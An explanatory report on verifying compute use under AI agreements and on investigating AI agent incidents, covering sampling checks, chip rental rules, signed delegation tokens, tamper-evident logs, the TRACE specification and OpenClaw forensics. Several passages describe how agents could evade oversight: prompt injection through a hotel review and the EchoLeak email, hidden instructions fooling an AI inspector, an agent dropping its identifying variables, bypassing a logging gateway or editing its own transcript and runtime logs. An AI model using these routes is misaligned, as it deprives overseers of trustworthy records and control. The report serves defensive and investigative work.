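Checking 300 intervals gives nearly the same assurance for a small cluster as for an enormous one, so large sites need to check a much smaller share of their work. But the formula assumes that the evaluation detects every violation in the intervals it checks. If it detects only half of them, the chance of catching a violation with 300 intervals falls from 95% to 78%.

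Random checks are much better at finding widespread cheating than at finding one serious incident. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 170,000 of those requests helped with a cyberattack, 300 random checks would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding one of them. An investigator who already knows when the attack happened can do much better by opening the intervals from that time. For investigations, the taps' main benefit may be preserving evidence that the data centre can't rewrite later.

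### What the checks would miss

Taps can't record data from chips that the verifier doesn't know about. A chip registry could help to find them, but it would miss smuggled chips and many older ones. Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further.

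A developer could also spread a training run over many sites. Rahman calculates that each site could use less than 40 megabits a second, while the average American household connection offers 310 for downloads and 57 for uploads. The sites could encrypt their traffic, vary its timing and send it through intermediaries. Rahman concludes that monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, and favours encouraging whistleblowers, tracking chips and limiting the memory of unregistered clusters.

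Declared data centres could take part in such a run too. If 23 clusters each had the same 300,000 unexplained chip-hours in one month, those hours would be enough for about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Distributed training wastes some of that computation, but a verifier who excused a 4% gap at every site could still miss a very large run. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps across all the sites that one developer or government controls.

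Mislabelled jobs are easier to catch when the false label implies a different computation. If the owner describes a training run as a weather simulation, re-running the simulation won't reproduce the recorded traffic. An accurate label can still leave out the job's purpose. An approved model can look for security flaws for a program's developer or for a criminal, and the computation looks much the same. Cankaya considers the secret use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to detect, and suggests that AI inspectors could read the opened intervals. An inspector could misjudge what it reads, or follow instructions the cheat hid in the text.

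Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that classifying jobs from their power use and other telemetry, without reading any contents, would probably be difficult against a state trying to disguise its work. They see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can send out text but can't exchange the much larger updates that training usually needs. Low-communication training methods like those Rahman studied make such limits harder to set.

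Honest intervals can also fail to reproduce, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit, a disk can fail, or the evaluation software can have bugs. Suppose this happens to 0.1% of them. By the same formula, a verifier who opens 300 intervals would find at least one failure 26% of the time, even if nobody cheated. Treating every failure as a violation would soon wreck an agreement, but a cheat could exploit a verifier who routinely excused them. Cankaya recommends measuring the usual error rate before the system goes into use and agreeing in advance on how to investigate failures. A data centre with a 0.1% error rate in testing and a 2% rate in use would then have to explain the difference.

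### Who rented the chips

A job record usually names an account, so the investigator still has to find out who was behind it. Until November 2026, American export rules controlled who could buy advanced chips but generally not who could rent them in a foreign data centre. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency has acted to stop companies from renting chips to get around the restrictions on buying them.

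The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and those customers' direct and indirect owners. The checks are meant to identify companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will give such companies "significant" computing power.

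The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,840, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

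The threshold leaves room for a sizeable training run. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, 760 H100s could perform almost 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. A customer could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, which gives customers a reason to describe other work as a recommender system. A data centre that checked only a customer's ownership wouldn't notice the false description, but its storage logs and chip telemetry might show that the job didn't look like a recommender system.

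Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote before the rule, propose audits that would help with both problems. Twice a year, each cloud company would use its job and billing records to calculate how many operations each large customer had performed. It would check the total against all the hours it had billed and report the results to the government or an approved auditor. Cloud companies would also share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud, which would make it easier to spot someone who split a job among five companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and warn that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need unusual amounts of computing power.

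Identity checks are also only as reliable as the documents behind them. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a chip seller can collect a customer's registration, ownership structure and intended use, then check the names against government lists. A cloud company could do the same, but a front company with a plausible business and a clean owner would probably pass. An investigator should therefore find out who paid, as in the Hao Global case.

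## Signed agent tokens: who is acting and on whose authority

Online services record which account took each action, but an agent often logs in as somebody else. Ana may give her agent her password, or a company may give one key to all its agents. If Ana's agent then deletes a folder, the log will show that Ana deleted it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, finds that services often log an agent's actions exactly as they log its user's.

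Even a key that belongs to one agent is weak evidence of who used it, because anyone who finds the key can copy it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that people leave passwords and keys unprotected in settings files and logs. Signed agent tokens, which name the agent, its user and its limits, are meant to replace these shared secrets.

Some logs can already separate the two. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration for Amazon's cloud in which a coding agent called Amp runs commands on an engineer's laptop. Amazon's log entry for one command included these fields:

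| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Person | aidan |
| Agent | amp |
| Agent session | T-01a23088-452b-732d-aa36-8e4103be2f0d |
| Device | The laptop's serial number |
| Evidence of an agent | env |

"Env" means the tool found the agent's name in the environment variables, which are settings one program passes to another. If a storage folder went missing, an investigator could use the log entry to find the session in which the agent deleted it.

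### A delegation chain for a hotel booking

The log entry above involves one person and one agent. Suppose instead that Ana asks an AI travel agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon and lets it spend up to $400. The travel agent allows a hotel-booking agent, run by another company, to spend up to $150. The booking agent reserves a room for $138. The two grants form a delegation chain, and the booking agent sends both to the hotel with its payment request.

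| | Ana's grant | Travel agent's grant | Payment request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Ana | Travel agent | Hotel-booking agent |
| Recipient | Travel agent | Hotel-booking agent | Hotel |
| Permitted action | Book flights and hotels | Book a hotel | Book one room for 12 March |
| Amount | Up to $400 | Up to $150 | $138 |
| Further grants | One | None | None |
| Purpose | Trip to Lisbon | One night near the airport | Room reservation |
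| Expiry | 6:00 pm | 3:00 pm | 2:05 pm |

In practice, an app would probably hold Ana's private key and sign once she approves. Each grant also contains the recipient's public key, which lets the hotel check the chain:

1. The hotel checks Ana's signature with a public key that it has reason to trust, perhaps because her bank has certified it.
2. It takes the travel agent's public key from Ana's grant and uses it to check the signature on the travel agent's grant.
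3. It takes the booking agent's key from that grant and checks the payment request, which includes a fresh random number so that nobody can use the request twice.
4. It confirms that nothing has expired and that no step exceeds the one before it. Here, $138 is less than $150, which is less than $400.

If the booking agent changed its limit from $150 to $350, the travel agent's signature would no longer verify. The booking agent also couldn't write itself a new grant, because Ana's grant names the travel agent's key.

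The hotel can't see how much of the $400 is left. The travel agent may already have spent $390 on a flight. It could also grant $150 each to ten booking agents, and each grant would pass the hotel's checks even though they add up to $1,500. Someone who sees all the payments, such as Ana's bank, has to keep the running total.

The chain also leaves out most of what Ana asked for. If she asked for a quiet room and the agent booked one above a nightclub, every signature would still be valid. An investigator would need her original instructions to find out whether the agent had ignored them.

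### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, the Agent Identity Protocol. The person or system that starts a task signs an opening block that sets the permissions, budget, expiry time and maximum number of further grants. Each agent that delegates part of the work adds a signed block with narrower limits and a written purpose. The agent that finishes the work can add a completion block with the cost of the work and a hash of the result.

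Long-lived agents have names tied to a web domain, where the operator publishes their public keys. A helper that exists for only a few minutes uses its own public key as its name. That name doesn't identify an owner, so an investigator has to follow the chain back to the agent that created the helper.

The protocol works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting agents to tools. Prakash cites a 2025 security scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer those tools. The scan found that none of the servers authenticated the agents calling them. MCP has since added optional support for OAuth, a standard that apps use to ask users for access to data such as their calendars.

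Signed tokens would add very little delay. Checking a token with a single grant took 0.049 milliseconds in one version of the software and 0.189 milliseconds in another. Each further grant added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a test where one agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated work to another, the tokens added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.75 seconds, or less than 0.1%. Everything ran on one machine, so these figures leave out delays such as fetching a public key from another company's website.

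The security tests are less informative. Prakash tried 600 attacks of six kinds, and the protocol rejected them all. Ordinary signed tokens failed to stop two kinds, delegating more times than allowed and leaving the purpose blank, because they have no rules on either point. But an agent can satisfy the protocol's purpose rule by entering any word. None of the attacks used a stolen token that was still valid or an agent that an attacker had tricked.

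Completion blocks are also weak evidence, because by default the agent reports on its own work. In the sample block, the result hash begins with e3b0c4, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The value is presumably a placeholder, but an agent that had produced nothing could sign the same block and the signature would verify. The protocol lets the delegating agent or an outside checker add a second signature, but doesn't require one.

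The first version supports only Ed25519, one of the signature schemes whose security Valsorda doubts. Prakash leaves support for other schemes to a later version.

### Other kinds of token

Several other kinds of credential can identify an agent, and an operator may combine them.

| Credential | What the service learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web token naming user and agent | Which agent acts for which user | Everyone has to trust the server that issues it |
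| Short-lived workload identity | Which running program is calling | Doesn't show whom the program works for |
| Token that its holder can narrow | The limits that apply to this agent | Hard to cancel early |
| Signed web request | Which operator's agent sent the request | Usually doesn't show the user's permission |
| Signed payment mandate | Which purchase the user approved | Covers only payments |

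Web tokens are the easiest to adopt because many services already use OAuth. An authorization server gets Ana's permission and then issues a signed token. As South explains, the token can name Ana as the user and name the agent in a separate "act" (actor) field. To delegate, the travel agent exchanges its token at the server for a narrower one. The server can refuse a suspicious request, but the hotel and both agents' operators have to trust the same server or set up their servers to trust each other.

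RFC 8693, the standard for these token exchanges, lets the server list earlier agents inside the new token. Prakash's objection that an exchange leaves no record of the original chain is therefore too strong. But the agents don't sign their entries, so the list is only as reliable as the server that wrote it.

A workload identity distinguishes one running program from another. SPIFFE, a standard that Prakash says Uber, Stripe and Netflix use, gives each program a short-lived certificate after checking properties such as where it is running. If a company runs a thousand copies of the same agent, the certificates can show which copy called a service. This works best within one company. South points out that an outsider can't see the environment the program runs in, so can't repeat the check behind the certificate.

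Tokens that a holder can narrow are better suited to long delegation chains, because an agent can add limits without contacting a server. Macaroons, an early design, do this with a secret key and a chain of hashes:

new tag = hash(old tag joined to the new restriction)

The travel agent passes on the restriction and the new tag but not the old one, so the booking agent can't work backwards to remove the $150 limit. To check the token, however, the hotel needs the secret key behind the first tag, and with that key it could also forge a token. The hotel's copy would therefore prove little in a dispute with Ana. Biscuit, the token format that the Agent Identity Protocol builds on, avoids this problem by using public-key signatures, which the hotel can check but can't forge.

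Many agents are never asked for a token because they use ordinary websites through a browser, clicking buttons as a person would. South warns that this bypasses the permission checks built for software. Signed web requests partly solve the problem. Under RFC 9421, a standard for signing web traffic, an agent's software can sign the address it is visiting and the time of the request. The website checks the signature with a key the operator published, which stops an unrelated program from using the operator's name. The signature needn't identify the customer, so after an incident the operator may have to match the request to its own customer records.

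A payment mandate records what the buyer agreed to. In the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs the final basket and its price, while one who leaves the agent to shop alone signs conditions in advance, such as "a quiet hotel room for under $150". The signed basket is better evidence in a dispute, because the two sides could still argue about whether a room met a condition like "quiet".

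### Standards for agent identity

The components of signed agent tokens predate AI agents, but there is no agreed way to combine them. Otsuka and colleagues compared the main standards and proposals in April 2026 and found that methods for proving a caller's identity were the most mature. Standards partly covered simple delegation, but none handled delegation chains with several steps. One architecture proposal still had unfinished security sections marked "TODO".

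In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how companies might identify agents and what information an agent's identity should include. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a November conference session. NIST plans to follow the paper with a project that demonstrates how to identify agents and control what they can access.

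In the August post, NIST recommended giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates it. It also favoured short-lived tokens that allow only narrow actions at a particular service. In October, NIST published a second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). These posts are guidance and don't require anyone to adopt a particular token. NIST is still collecting comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence).

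The project may not help the hotel much. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that NIST doesn't currently aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although it may do so later. A company can give the same kind of credential to all the agents it controls, but the hotel has to deal with whatever agents outsiders send.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the groups responsible for OAuth and workload identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force's San Francisco meeting in November 2026. One topic was whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Standards writers haven't always been precise about this. If fifty copies of a booking agent share an identifier, an investigator may be able to tell from a log which software made a payment,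 but not which copy.

A separate session, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, covered how to trace agents' actions. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the task force uses to explore a topic, often before deciding whether to set up a working group. A finished standard for tracing agents may therefore not come soon.

Governments have similar gaps. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people expect more from today's identity systems than companies have built. Investigators can therefore expect to find a mix of credentials, including plain passwords, for some time.

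### How tokens fail

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copies one from a log can use it until it expires. With proof of possession, the token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key, and the agent has to sign each request with the matching private key. A copied token is then useless by itself, but a thief who controls the agent's machine may be able to make the machine sign requests.

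An attacker can also trick the agent without attacking the token. If hidden instructions in a hotel review persuaded the booking agent to pay a fake hotel, the chain would still lead back to Ana. But her limits would cap that payment at $150, a protection she wouldn't have if she had given the agent her bank password.

One defence is to keep the credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a design called SUDP, in which the user approves a precise description of an operation and a separate custodian carries it out. Ana would see the fake hotel's name before any money moved. But if she had already approved forty requests that day, she might click "allow" without reading the description. NIST warns that frequent requests train people to do this, so a recorded approval doesn't show that the person understood it.

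A valid token doesn't prove which model is running either. The operator can replace the model and keep the same agent name and key. A dishonest operator could also put the wrong weight hash in the token, just as it could in an inference certificate. Otsuka and colleagues also note that people can copy agents and run them in many places at once. Unless hardware prevents anyone from copying the key, two actions under one agent's name could come from two machines.

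Some agents present no token, or one that can't be traced to a person or organisation. MCP has allowed programs to register themselves and receive credentials automatically. South points out that open registration creates anonymous clients with no link to a real developer or organisation. A log might show that "TravelHelper" made a booking even though nobody knows who runs it, so investigators need other ways to find the operator.

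Missing agent labels can also mislead investigators, because an agent may have been responsible for an action even if the log entry names only the engineer. Steele uses Apple's App Attest to prove that a request came from an unaltered copy of the tool, so an agent can't simply replace the tool with one that reports false information. But an agent could start the genuine tool without the environment variables that identify it as an agent. Steele describes the agent detection as "best-effort" and intends it to improve operations rather than stop a determined agent.

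### Cancelling a token too late

The Agent Identity Protocol relies on tokens that last less than an hour, and its software doesn't check whether anyone has cancelled them. Suppose a thief steals a bearer token at 2:00, Ana notices at 2:10 and the token expires at 3:00. If the thief makes one $150 purchase a minute and nobody tracks the total, Ana could lose another $7,500 after noticing the theft.

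A service could check with the issuer that the token is still valid before every purchase. This would prevent most of the later losses, but it would add a delay and stop honest agents from working when the issuer is offline. It would also show the issuer where Ana's agent is shopping.

Delegation makes cancellation harder because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, an agent can continue its part of a task after the agent that delegated it has changed the plan. If Ana cancels the trip, her travel agent may stop while the booking agent still reserves a room. Cancelling everything connected to the travel agent could go too far, because the booking agent may also work for other people. A system called VERA instead removes one link from a map of all grants of authority, so the booking agent loses the authority it received through Ana's travel agent but keeps any it received another way.

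Short lifetimes also create a problem for investigators, who may need to check a token long after it expires. In Prakash's example, an agent's public key is valid from March to June and is posted on a website that the agent's operator controls. An investigator who obtains a token from March in September needs that key, which the operator may have removed. A hotel that expects disputes should therefore store the token with a copy of the key and a trusted timestamp.

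### Privacy and the case for identification

The main argument for identifying agents is that someone should be accountable for the harm they cause. SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, argues that every working agent needs a unique identifier and a delegation chain leading back to a responsible legal person. Without these, a hotel that receives fifty fraudulent bookings may be unable to tell whether they came from one customer, fifty customers or a faulty booking agent.

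A court can hardly divide responsibility among parties it can't identify, but knowing who they are doesn't settle who should pay. If an agent exceeds its budget, the fault might lie with its user, its operator or the developer of the model. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

The objection is that these identifiers could also be used to track the people behind the agents. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An ordinary browsing history might show that this person visited several airline websites, whereas the agent's instructions could reveal their health, finances and plan to change jobs. If every service sees the same identifier, the services could combine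 their data about the person.

The Lisbon booking shows how a delegation chain can expose information even without an attack. The hotel receives Ana's name, her $400 budget and the purpose of the trip. It also learns that the booking agent can pay $150, so a hotel that sees the token before quoting a price could charge $150 for a $138 room. The Agent Identity Protocol requires services to reject a grant with a blank purpose. A stated purpose helps a later investigator, but the requirement could also encourage agents to disclose private details.

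A service often doesn't need the person's identity. As Flanagan points out, it can verify that an agent has permission to act without knowing who gave that permission. A hotel, for example, mainly needs to know that someone has authorised the payment and that it will receive the money.

One way to provide this is to give Ana a different pseudonym at each service:

pseudonym = hash(issuer's secret joined to Ana's account and the service's name)

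The hotel sees the same pseudonym whenever Ana returns, so it can recognise a repeat customer or block an abusive one. The airline sees a different pseudonym, and the two companies can't link the pseudonyms without the issuer's secret. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already supports identifiers that differ between services.

Ana's personal agent needs separate public keys too, because one key used everywhere would identify her as effectively as her name. Her card number, email address or passport can also connect the pseudonyms, so the method is more useful for reading a website or asking for a price than for checking in to a hotel.

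The purpose of the trip can stay private if the token contains a salted commitment instead of the text. The hotel stores the commitment, and Ana's app keeps the text and the salt in case an investigator needs them. The spending limit needs a different solution, because someone has to check it before the payment. Ana's bank could check the limit and tell the hotel only that it approves $138.

Pseudonyms would hinder investigations if nobody could connect them to a person, so the issuer can keep a secret record of who holds each one and disclose a holder's identity only for cause, such as a court order or evidence of fraud that meets an agreed standard. For the disputed booking, the issuer would identify the customer without giving the hotel a list of Ana's other trips.

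This arrangement gives the issuer a lot of power. A thief or dishonest employee who obtained its records could identify every customer, and an issuer in another country might ignore a valid request. Splitting the decryption key between two organisations would prevent either from looking people up alone, but both would have to cooperate during an urgent investigation. They would also have to keep the records for much longer than the tokens last, because a victim may not discover the fraud for months.

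## Tamper-evident logs of actions and transactions

If hidden instructions in a hotel review lead Ana's booking agent to pay a fake hotel $150, the delegation chain shows that she let the agent spend the money, but not why it paid the wrong company. To find out why, an investigator needs a log of what the agent read and did, and some way to tell whether anyone has altered the log.

### What a log has to contain

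Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a vague request or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled information, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, though the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

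Ana's loss could involve all three. The scaffolding failed to filter the review, the review contained the instructions, and the agent treated them as if they came from her. Different parts of the log would help establish each cause:

| Log contents | Causes they help establish |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | System |
| User's request | Contextual |
| Web pages, emails and other outside text | Contextual |
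| Inputs and outputs of the scaffolding | System |
| Model's replies and actions, including tool calls | All three |
| Model's reasoning, where available | All three |
| Times, session identifiers and locations | All three |
| Model version and settings | All three, mainly by helping investigators re-run the agent |
| Tool versions, permissions, results and errors | Contextual |

The list has no separate entry for approvals, but a log should record who approved an action, when, and the exact text they saw. If the approval came half a second after the request, the person probably didn't read it.

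A log of users' messages alone can fail to show why an AI system behaved as it did. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The users' messages would not have explained this. A log of an agent's clicks can be just as unhelpful, because "clicked Pay" doesn't show what was in the basket. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

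They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Public advisories describe what happened but not whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and any reasoning text. They would also need the change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether the fix was adequate.

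### Making changes detectable

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which the recorder hashes each entry together with the previous hash:

```
h1 = hash(entry 1: request for a room, up to $150)
h2 = hash(entry 2: text of the hotel review, joined to h1)
h3 = hash(entry 3: payment of $150, joined to h2)
```

If someone removes the hidden instructions from entry 2, its hash changes and no longer fits h3. The mismatch exposes anyone who can alter a few lines but can't replace everything after them. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute the hashes, which takes seconds even for a million short entries. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

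A signature on the latest hash stops an intruder who can write to the file but doesn't have the signing key, though it doesn't stop the operator, who has the key. According to the documentation for *cMCP*, an open-source gateway that checks and logs agents' tool calls, anyone with a software signing key can rebuild a valid chain afterwards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that requires a hash chain but makes signatures optional, so a log in that format might offer no protection against someone who can rewrite the file.

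Hash chains are also slow to check. An auditor who noted the latest hash in March would have to process every later entry to confirm that September's log still builds on it. A log that uses a Merkle tree needs only a short consistency proof. Take the tree of eight records from the start of this report, and suppose the auditor noted the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H1234 joined to H56. The operator now supplies H1234, H56 and H78, and the auditor

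1. joins H1234 with H56, hashes them and checks that the result is the old root;
2. joins H56 with H78 and hashes them to get H5678;
3. joins H1234 with H5678, hashes them and checks that the result is the new root.

Both roots depend on the same H1234 and H56, so the first six entries can't have changed. Anyone who kept an earlier root can use this proof to detect a rewritten log. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The tree also allows an inclusion proof, which could show Ana's bank that her payment is in the log without revealing other customers' payments.

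Both proofs offer little protection if only the operator has the old roots, so outsiders should keep copies. If the operator sends them a root every hour on the hour, it can still alter the record of a payment logged at 2:05 until it sends the 3:00 root. Any later change would conflict with the outsiders' copy of that root.

An operator could also keep two logs, showing a regulator the one without the payment and an insurer the one with it. Each log would pass every check if examined alone. But if the regulator and the insurer compare signed roots for the same number of entries, the mismatch proves that the operator kept two versions. Independent witnesses can check for this routinely by signing a new root only if it extends the last one they signed, and readers can refuse any root that too few witnesses have signed.

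In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a custodian independent of the agent's operator keeps the log and issues a receipt for each record. The operator can remove a sensitive field before signing if the record keeps a SHA-256 hash of the original value. The hash of a short value, such as a surname, would also need a salt.

### Receipts from both sides

Custodians and witnesses can protect only the entries they receive. To expose a missing entry, an investigator needs evidence from someone else who took part in the transaction. A receipt signed by both sides gives each of them a copy:

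1. The booking agent signs a request with the room, the price and a fresh random number.
2. The hotel signs a reply that includes the hash of the request.
3. The booking agent signs the hash of the reply and returns it.

If the agent's operator deletes the booking from its log, the hotel can still produce the receipt. If the hotel claims that the agreed price was $150 when it was $138, the operator can produce its own copy of the receipt.

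If the exchange stops before the agent returns the last signature, the hotel can prove that the agent requested the room but not that it received the confirmation. Two dishonest companies could also destroy both copies, and a fake hotel might never sign anything. In Ana's case, the bank's payment record would be more useful than a receipt from the thief.

*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, describes receipts signed only by the issuer. The signature makes it harder for the issuer to change its account later, but it doesn't show that the other party agreed.

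### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification meant to make an operator's records credible to people who don't trust the operator. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE had contributed the specification. The announcement lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as its developers, but TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter rather than a founding collaborator. The Linux Foundation now governs TRACE, and CoSAI hosts the technical work.

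*cMCP* is the reference implementation. The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway that runs inside a protected virtual machine. The gateway checks each call against a written policy, then allows, blocks or redacts it and adds the decision to a hash chain. It also produces a signed TRACE record, normally one per session. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026), Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, argues for evidence about individual calls. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so different servers can handle successive requests, and perhaps none of them sees the whole interaction. *cMCP* can produce a record for each call if an operator turns that option on.

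The sample record in *TRACE* mixes values with very different support. The division below follows from how *cMCP* produces its records:

| Value in the record | Support |
|---|---|
| Hash of the software in the protected machine | Hardware-signed attestation report |
| Hash of the policy loaded at startup | Hardware-signed attestation report |
| Hash of the tool calls and their number | Gateway's signature, made with a key kept inside the protected machine |
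| Model's name, version and weight hash | Usually a statement by the operator or model vendor |
| Data classification, such as "confidential" | A label somebody chose |
| Verdict that the evidence is acceptable | The verifier named in the record |

The project describes each field as independently verifiable, which is too strong. The sample names one of Anthropic's Claude models and includes a weight hash. An operator that rents a model over the internet has no copy of the weights to hash, so it can only repeat what the vendor tells it.

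Entries about tools can also be false before the gateway signs them. If a payment tool replies "refund sent" without sending the money, the gateway could record that reply accurately and still leave a false account of what happened. A bank statement is better evidence of a refund. Siddique says current records cover which tools the agent called and the policy decision on each call, while attestation of the tool server is planned for a later phase.

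A call that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry. If the agent can run commands on a machine with open internet access, it may be able to contact a service directly. The operator therefore has to block other routes out, and a TRACE record alone doesn't show that the operator has done so.

An investigator should also check the gateway's mode, its hardware and the age of the attestation before relying on the signature. In "advisory" mode, *cMCP* logs a forbidden call but lets it proceed, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks the call. On its automatic setting, *cMCP* falls back to software if it finds no suitable hardware, and the operator can then reach the signing key. By default, it also accepts an attestation for up to 24 hours.

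Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, notes that TRACE doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful, and doesn't record the model's reasoning. Siddique acknowledges that TRACE, like other attestation, doesn't protect against physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

Its cryptography may also need replacing. The sample record contains a P-256 key, and *cMCP* signs with Ed25519. In light of the NSA's advisory, Valsorda recommends replacing both schemes with post-quantum signatures. TII is contributing post-quantum protection, but an investigator would have to check whether a particular record uses it.

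The Linux Foundation says the specification reached nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many companies use it. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OPAQUE, which has a commercial interest in wider use, cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to adopt such records. Siddique proposes keeping the format open while companies charge for vouching for the evidence, and concedes that this arrangement could concentrate power in a few of them.

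### A common format for conversations

A TRACE record contains a hash of the tool calls, so an investigator still needs the calls themselves. Different agents store these calls in different layouts, which makes their logs hard to compare. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for the full conversation.

The format has separate entries for user messages, model replies, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. Each entry can point to its parent, so an investigator can follow a branching conversation. For coding agents, the record can also show which lines of a file the agent wrote and which version of the code the agent started from. A signed envelope makes later changes to the finished record detectable.

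One stated goal is to ensure that the record matches the conversation that took place. The envelope can't ensure this alone, because a dishonest recorder can invent a conversation and sign it. The draft relies on attestation for evidence of how the recorder worked. Many records would also be translated from an agent's own log format, and a faulty translator could drop an entry before the record is signed, so investigators should also ask for the original log.

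The August version, like Sharif's draft, is an individual submission with no formal standing as a standard. An operator that adopts either one now may have to convert its logs again.

### What investigators can recover from OpenClaw

Many agents have none of these protections, but investigators can still learn a lot from their ordinary files. OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own machines and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can send emails, control a browser and run commands. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed a February 2026 version on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files each action had changed.

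The session transcript was the best evidence. It contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, any reasoning text the model vendor returned, and each tool call with its arguments and result. It may also record how long shell commands took and whether they failed. Telegram messages can include the sender's name, username and numeric ID. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator may still be able to read it.

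When an OpenClaw agent starts a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as coming from a "user", even though no person wrote it. OpenClaw's other records can show which agent started the helper. Scheduled tasks can also run without a new request. With some models, the owner sees only the final answer, while the transcript includes the tool calls and reasoning behind it, so a deletion in the transcript doesn't show that the owner knew about it at the time.

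Tampering is a more serious problem. The transcript is an ordinary file in the owner's home folder, and an agent that can run commands may be able to edit it unless the owner has restricted the agent's access. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with OpenClaw's separate runtime logs. If a tool call appears in those logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have altered the transcript.

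That comparison may be possible only briefly, because OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. The cleanup runs when the program starts or its logging settings change, so an owner who restarts a misbehaving agent could destroy the evidence. An investigator should copy the disk first. The copy will probably include working passwords and access keys, which OpenClaw stores alongside the transcripts, so the owner should replace these credentials promptly. An agent running under the same account might be able to edit the runtime logs, which is a good reason to send them to another machine.

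OpenClaw also doesn't save the full text the model received before each decision. The program assembles that text from the conversation, memory files, settings and tool descriptions, all of which may change later. In a long conversation, the program replaces earlier text with a summary. Investigators can recover some of the missing context from dated backups of the settings, or from file contents that the agent read or wrote during the session. The transcript won't show changes the owner made to a memory file by hand.

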